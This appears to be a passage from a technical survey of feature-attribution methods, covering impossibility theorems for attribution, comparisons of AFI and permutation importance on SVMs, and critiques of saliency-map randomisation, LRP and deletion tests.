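Some failures don't need an attacker. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret prove that two reasonable requirements conflict. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the score has the form $w \cdot x + b$. The requirements are:

- **Weak dependence on inputs:** within a region, the attribution depends only on $w$ and $b$, not on the particular input.
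- **Completeness:** the attribution and the input together are enough to recover the score.

No attribution with one number per feature can meet both requirements in general. With $d$ features, the formula has $d$ weights and a bias, but the attribution has only $d$ numbers. For example, the scores $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$ have the same gradient, 2, so you can't tell from the gradient which score the network computed. ReLU networks without biases don't have this conflict.

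The gradient therefore satisfies weak dependence but not completeness. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference between the score and a reference score among the features, and their values vary within a region. AFI also describes a region, but it drops the RAF's constant and the signs of the coefficients, so it can't recover the score even for a linear SVM.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can show how a score responds when one feature changes. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and its average over a baseline distribution. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution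 is what it would be for its own function alone.

The theorem makes two assumptions about a feature $j$ and the interval within $\delta$ of its current value:

1. The feature can vary throughout this interval and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to values just beyond it or further out within the feature's range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour within the interval, it includes the models that behave this way there, whatever the other features do, and continue outside as any continuous function made of two linear pieces.

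Now take any two behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score, and any test that uses only the attributions to tell them apart. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest probability of recognising the second behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity its lowest probability of recognising the first. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such test has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

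A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare these two scores:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{if } x \le 0.8 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

Both scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first score and lowers the second. An applicant told only that income has a positive attribution can't tell whether earning more would help.

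The gradient distinguishes these two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, it can perfectly separate models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are much less sensitive, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on the changed inputs.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and real models might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a baseline for which the average of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, any complete and linear attribution has a different sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of models.

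The theorem doesn't cover PFI, LIME, the gradient or AFI, because they aren't complete in this sense. It also doesn't directly cover DeepLIFT, whose attributions depend on more than the function the classifier computes. But the one-feature example applies to DeepLIFT, since its contributions must also add up to 1. The theorem doesn't affect proofs that a label can't change, because these are based on the inputs in a region and don't rely on attributions.

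### Starting from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They consider smooth scores with features between 0 and 1, and attributions that satisfy three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the score at a baseline $x'$.
- A feature that the score ignores gets zero.
- The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions.

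For any point $x_0$, such an attribution must equal

$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. If small changes to the model also cause only small changes in its attributions, the remainder's length is at most $LdM/2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the score, and $L$ limits how fast attributions can change with the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that all such methods resemble gradient × input and may share its problems.

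This is exactly right for linear models, where $M$ is zero. For nonlinear models, the bound can be too loose to show any resemblance. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), $M$ is 1 and the first condition forces $L$ to be at least 1.41. The bound then allows a remainder larger than the whole score, which is 1. The bound doesn't apply to a ReLU, because a ReLU has a sharp corner. It does apply to a smoothed ReLU, but it grows without limit as the smoothed version approaches the original.

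Their alternative keeps only the third condition, along with a continuity requirement. It begins with functions simple enough to have an obvious explanation, which equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. If the input's first feature lies within the rectangle's horizontal range, it gets credit equal to the rectangle's height, and the second feature gets credit equal to the width in the same way. A tall rectangle hardly restricts the second feature, so most of the credit should go to the first. Adding up many small rectangles approximates any continuous score, and in the limit the attributions for two features are

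$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy$$

Each feature's attribution is the average score when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. FIRM computes the same average in its first step if the features are independent and uniformly distributed. These attributions depend only on the function, so they satisfy implementation invariance.

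Without the second condition, a feature that the score ignores can receive nonzero importance. For example, the score $x_1$ ignores the second feature, but $\phi_2$ is 0.5 at every input. Subtracting the overall average score would correct this, but that is a further choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that different attributions for the simple functions lead to several existing methods, so users of the framework must still choose a starting attribution that suits their question.

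## How well do these measures predict what a classifier does?

A measure can satisfy requirements such as implementation invariance and still rank features badly, so researchers also change a classifier's inputs, weights or training data and compare the effects with the importances. Pal and colleagues compared AFI and PFI in this way on the nine SVMs from their LIME comparison, three for each of the Adult, Compas and German datasets.

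### AFI and label changes

For their baseline, they drew between 2,000 and 10,000 random points from the whole input space, changed one numerical feature by up to a fixed amount (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and counted how often the label changed.

For a linear SVM, AFI should match this count closely. Suppose the score is $0.5x_1 - x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1. A change of up to 0.2 in $x_1$ moves the score by at most 0.1, so it can change the label only when the score is within 0.1 of zero, as it is for about 10% of points. The same change in $x_2$ can change the label for about 20% of points. The AFI values, 0.5 and 1, have the same ratio. Nonlinear kernels are therefore a more informative test of AFI.

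As with LIME, Pal and colleagues converted the results to grades and measured the Euclidean distance between them. The table gives distances from the baseline for the ten features they graded in the German data, with changes of up to 0.4. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its published grades.

| German SVM | AFI | PFI | Grade of 6 for every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0 | 3.16 | 3.32 |
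| RBF | 1.73 | 4.24 | 3.74 |
| Polynomial | 4.47 | 5.74 | 3.46 |

AFI was closer than PFI to the baseline for all three SVMs, but for the polynomial SVM, giving every feature the same grade would have been closer than either. Calculated from the printed grades, AFI's correlations with the baseline are 0.97 for the linear SVM, 0.88 for the RBF SVM and −0.06 for the polynomial SVM. PFI's are 0.58, 0.14 and −0.57, in the same order. So for the polynomial SVM, AFI was closer than PFI but still didn't predict which features change the label.

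The paper reports ten combinations of sample size and amount of change for each SVM, or 90 comparisons in all. AFI was closer to the baseline in 65, tied in 14 and further away in 11. It tied in all ten comparisons for the Compas RBF SVM and was further away in all ten for the Compas polynomial SVM.

AFI took at most 0.48 seconds for any SVM, while PFI took between 4 and 25,221 seconds. The baseline took only 14 to 18 seconds on the German SVMs, and it also needs no dataset or labels, so for a small SVM one can directly count how often a feature changes the label. AFI's speed matters more when a program needs many rankings, as in the search for counterexamples.

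### Why AFI failed on some SVMs

Pal and colleagues attribute the result for the Compas polynomial SVM to imprecise approximation, citing how rarely SAVer could prove fairness for that SVM. We can use the table to check this explanation. Its second column gives the percentage of people for whom SAVer proved that changing numerical features by up to 5% leaves the label the same. The other columns give the range of distances over the ten settings.

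| SVM | Proved stable | AFI distance | PFI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 96.5 | 0–1.41 | 1.41–2.45 |
| Adult, RBF | 97.5 | 1.0–1.73 | 1.73–2.65 |
| Adult, polynomial | 0.5 | 0–1.41 | 1.0–1.41 |
| Compas, linear | 95.5 | 1.41–1.73 | 1.73–2.83 |
| Compas, RBF | 94.4 | 2.0–2.83 | 2.0–2.83 |
| Compas, polynomial | 0.5 | 4.12–4.24 | 2.45–3.74 |
| German, linear | 87.5 | 1.0–1.73 | 3.0–3.74 |
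| German, RBF | 2.0 | 1.0–2.24 | 3.46–4.47 |
| German, polynomial | 78.5 | 3.46–4.90 | 4.58–5.74 |

SAVer did just as badly on the Adult polynomial SVM, but AFI's grades for that SVM matched the baseline exactly in seven of the ten settings. The two SVMs even have the same kernel parameters, with degree 3 and a constant of 3. On the German data, SAVer proved the output stable for far more people with the polynomial SVM than with the RBF SVM, but AFI was much more accurate for the RBF SVM.

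A large error term therefore doesn't by itself predict a wrong ranking. In the two-feature SVM with a quadratic kernel, for example, the error term is at least as large as the smaller importance, yet both importances are exactly right. The rate of successful proofs is also a poor guide to the size of the error term in global AFI, because that rate depends on how far people are from the decision boundary and comes from proofs on small boxes, where approximation errors are smaller.

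Approximation could still be the cause of the Compas failure. An experiment could test this by recording how far each feature moves the score at the sampled points, as well as whether the label changes. If AFI predicted how far the score moves but not whether the label changes, approximation would not be the cause.

The results for the Adult and Compas RBF SVMs may reveal little about nonlinear kernels, because both use a very small $\gamma$ of 0.01. Moving a numerical feature across its whole range then changes the exponent by at most 0.01. Even two people at opposite ends of six numerical features and in different categories for eight others have a similarity of 0.80. For exponents this small, $e^{-t}$ is close to $1 - t$, so the score is roughly

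$$s(z) \approx \sum_i w_i y_i \left(1 - \gamma \lVert x_i - z \rVert^2\right) - b$$

Expanding the square gives a term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ that is the same for every support vector. Standard SVM training makes the signed weights $w_i y_i$ add up to zero, so this term cancels and the rest is linear in $z$. This is inferred from the kernel settings, and Pal and colleagues didn't test it. The German RBF SVM uses $\gamma = 0.05$ and is probably less linear, so its result is better evidence that AFI works for nonlinear kernels.

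### Was the comparison fair to PFI?

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) defines PFI as a difference between two error rates, so the predictions that shuffling corrects partly cancel the ones it makes wrong. Suppose a binary classifier is right 65% of the time and shuffling a feature changes 20% of its predictions. If right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change, 13% of all predictions become wrong and 7% become right, so accuracy falls by only 6 points.

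AFI measures effect on the score, so counting label changes favours it. A baseline of lost accuracy on new data would have favoured PFI. A more informative comparison would also include a version of PFI that counts changed labels instead of measuring lost accuracy.

The choice of points favours AFI too. The baseline and global AFI both cover the whole input space, including regions that contain no real people, whereas PFI starts from real people. Shuffling can still produce implausible people, so *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for feature importance, also offers a conditional version of PFI, which draws replacement values that are plausible given the other features.

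Compas is the only dataset where PFI tied with AFI on one kernel and beat it on another. It is also the dataset where the SVMs were least accurate, at about 64% compared with 76% to 85% on the others. Pal and colleagues argue that PFI is reliable only for accurate models, but if that explained the results, PFI should have done worst on Compas.

The comparison also covers few features. It leaves out categorical features, so it doesn't test AFI on race in the Compas data. The rankings in the 2022 preprint contain only six of the 103 encoded features for Adult and seven of the 371 for Compas. Each SVM was trained once, so it isn't clear how much the distances would vary with different training data.

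In that preprint, Pal and colleagues used a weaker baseline. For each feature, they counted the people for whom SAVer could prove that varying it wouldn't change the label. If a proof failed, the person wasn't counted, even if the label never changed. AFI and the baseline also shared approximation errors. On the Adult polynomial SVM, the feature AFI ranked first could provably vary by 0.1 without changing the label for 95.2% of people. For each of the other five features, SAVer could prove this for fewer than 30%. The published baseline led to the opposite conclusion about this kind of SVM, so the result depends on the choice of baseline.

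### Randomising a network's weights

If a heatmap explains what a neural network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomising image classifiers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and comparing the heatmaps before and after.

Gradients changed substantially, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues note that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

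The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how the heatmaps were compared. When positive and negative importances were kept separate, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the heatmaps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input explains much of this similarity, because a blank pixel with value zero gets no importance whatever the weights are, so the shape of the object remains.

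In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

### Relevance rules that ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules have a similar problem, and explained why. The rule that counts only positive contributions multiplies the relevances by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries at each layer. If $v$ selects the class to explain, the relevances of the inputs are

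$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

Under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix of the form $c\gamma^\top$. The relevances then become $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$. Choosing another class changes only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which scales the whole heatmap, and the rescaling usually applied before display removes this difference.

This can happen quickly, for example in a network with two neurons per layer where each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other.

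| Layers passed | Explaining class 1 | Explaining class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs with two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the affected rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. On one photograph, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

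The problem also affects deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule with the common settings $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. The basic LRP rule avoids it because its results match gradient × input. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way.

Using the basic rule in the final layers and the alpha-beta rule in the earlier ones helps only partly. With this combination, randomising the weights in VGG-16 made some areas of the heatmap stronger or weaker but left the finer details much the same. Later layers combine the details into a prediction, so a heatmap that barely depends on those layers can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

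### Limits of randomisation tests

A heatmap can pass a randomisation test without being informative. A method that outputs random noise passes perfectly, because two noise images have nothing in common. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for the similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they score so well on these tests.

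A faithful heatmap may also stay similar when the later weights are randomised. If a patch of grass doesn't affect the output of the early layers, it can't affect the network's output, whatever the later weights are. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry values past the randomised weights, and Binder and colleagues found that class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated.

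Binder and his colleagues also ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced the most relevant patches of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how the output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked the two groups in the opposite order. Binder has an interest in the result because he helped to invent LRP, but the argument about noise holds regardless.

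These objections don't explain the cat and spaniel result, because Sixt and colleagues left that network's weights intact. A heatmap can also do well in an occlusion test without distinguishing between classes. If a photograph contains one animal, blurring the animal will probably lower the score for the correct class, even if the heatmap highlights the same pixels for every class.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects. One network learns to label the first object and another the second, so the researchers know which object each network should depend on. Both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. The paper concludes that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues found that a software bug had also affected the original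 test, keeping guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical when early layers were randomised.

Researchers still use the original procedure to test new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between heatmaps before and after randomisation, and treats this as evidence that its heatmaps show what the model responds to. The low correlations rule out a fixed edge detector, but heatmaps that are mostly noise would also produce them.

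### Deleting features and retraining

Deletion tests are closer to the question most users have, because they check whether the highest-ranked features affect the output. AttnLRP did best in its own paper's deletion tests, but less well when You et al. removed one token at a time. Both results can be correct, because removing several features together can change the output even when removing any one of them has no effect, as in the saturation example.

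The main difficulty is choosing a replacement for the deleted features. A photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange and not because the network has lost useful information. Blurring the patches reduces this problem but leaves some of the information.

The ROAR test deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well as the test images, then trains a new network, so that images with deleted pixels aren't unfamiliar to it. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones don't. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking in this test. So the test didn't distinguish integrated gradients, which responds to the later layers, from guided backpropagation, which largely ignores them.

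Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one being explained. If a classifier uses only one of two identical features, a faithful measure assigns all the importance to that feature. But when that feature is removed, a retrained classifier can use the other without losing accuracy, so ROAR would give the measure a poor score. ROAR is therefore better suited to choosing which data to collect than to checking an explanation of an existing classifier.

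### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to generate data from a known rule. Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije (2025), in *Support Vector-based Estimation of Multilinear Games for Feature Selection and Explanation*, created datasets of 1,000 examples whose labels depended on known features. They scored each method by the average rank it gave those features. If three features matter, a perfect method ranks them first, second and third, for an average of 2.

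Their own method trains an SVM with the kernel

$$k(x, z) = -1 + \prod_{i=1}^{d} (1 + x_i z_i)$$

which covers every product of different features. For 30 features that is over a billion terms, but the kernel makes it unnecessary to list them. The method then divides each term's coefficient equally among its features, as SHAP does, so both features in $x_1x_2$ get half. With ranges centred on zero, AFI would give both of them nothing.

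The documentation for ExplainPolySVM, a program listed on Ecosyste.ms, describes a similar test with five features. The label depends on whether this formula, plus some random noise, is above −1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_0(x_1 - x_2) - 0.15\,x_3^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}(x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$$

An SVM with a cubic kernel reached 95.7% accuracy on new data. This would be a hard case for AFI. Where all features are zero, the slope is 0.1 for every feature, so a measure based on slopes there would rank them equally. But $x_0$ also interacts with $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_4$ appears only in the final sum.

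In tests like these, the known answer describes the data and not necessarily the classifier. If an SVM failed to learn that $x_3$ matters, a faithful measure would give $x_3$ a low importance and be scored as wrong. Expert opinion has the same drawback. *Matching the Expert’s Knowledge via a Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance Measure* (Alfeo, 2025) uses manufacturing data for which specialists had stated how important they expected each feature to be, and reports that its new measure agreed with them better than existing measures did. Agreement makes an explanation easier to accept, but a measure that agrees with specialists could miss a classifier's reliance on a feature they would never expect.

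For some SVMs, researchers can get a known answer from the classifier itself. Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, use kernels for which the score, apart from its constant, can be written exactly as a finite sum of polynomial terms. They square the coefficients and calculate what share of the total belongs to single features, pairs and larger groups. For a score of $x_1x_2$ with both features centred on zero, the pair would account for the whole total. Such an expansion could show where AFI's coefficients are wrong, without depending on a sample of points or on how well the SVM learned the data.

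No study by other researchers appears to have tested AFI in any of these ways. The evidence for its rankings comes from nine SVMs trained by the people who proposed the measure. Reviewers did check Pal and colleagues' software, which received the conference's Functional, Reusable and Available badges.
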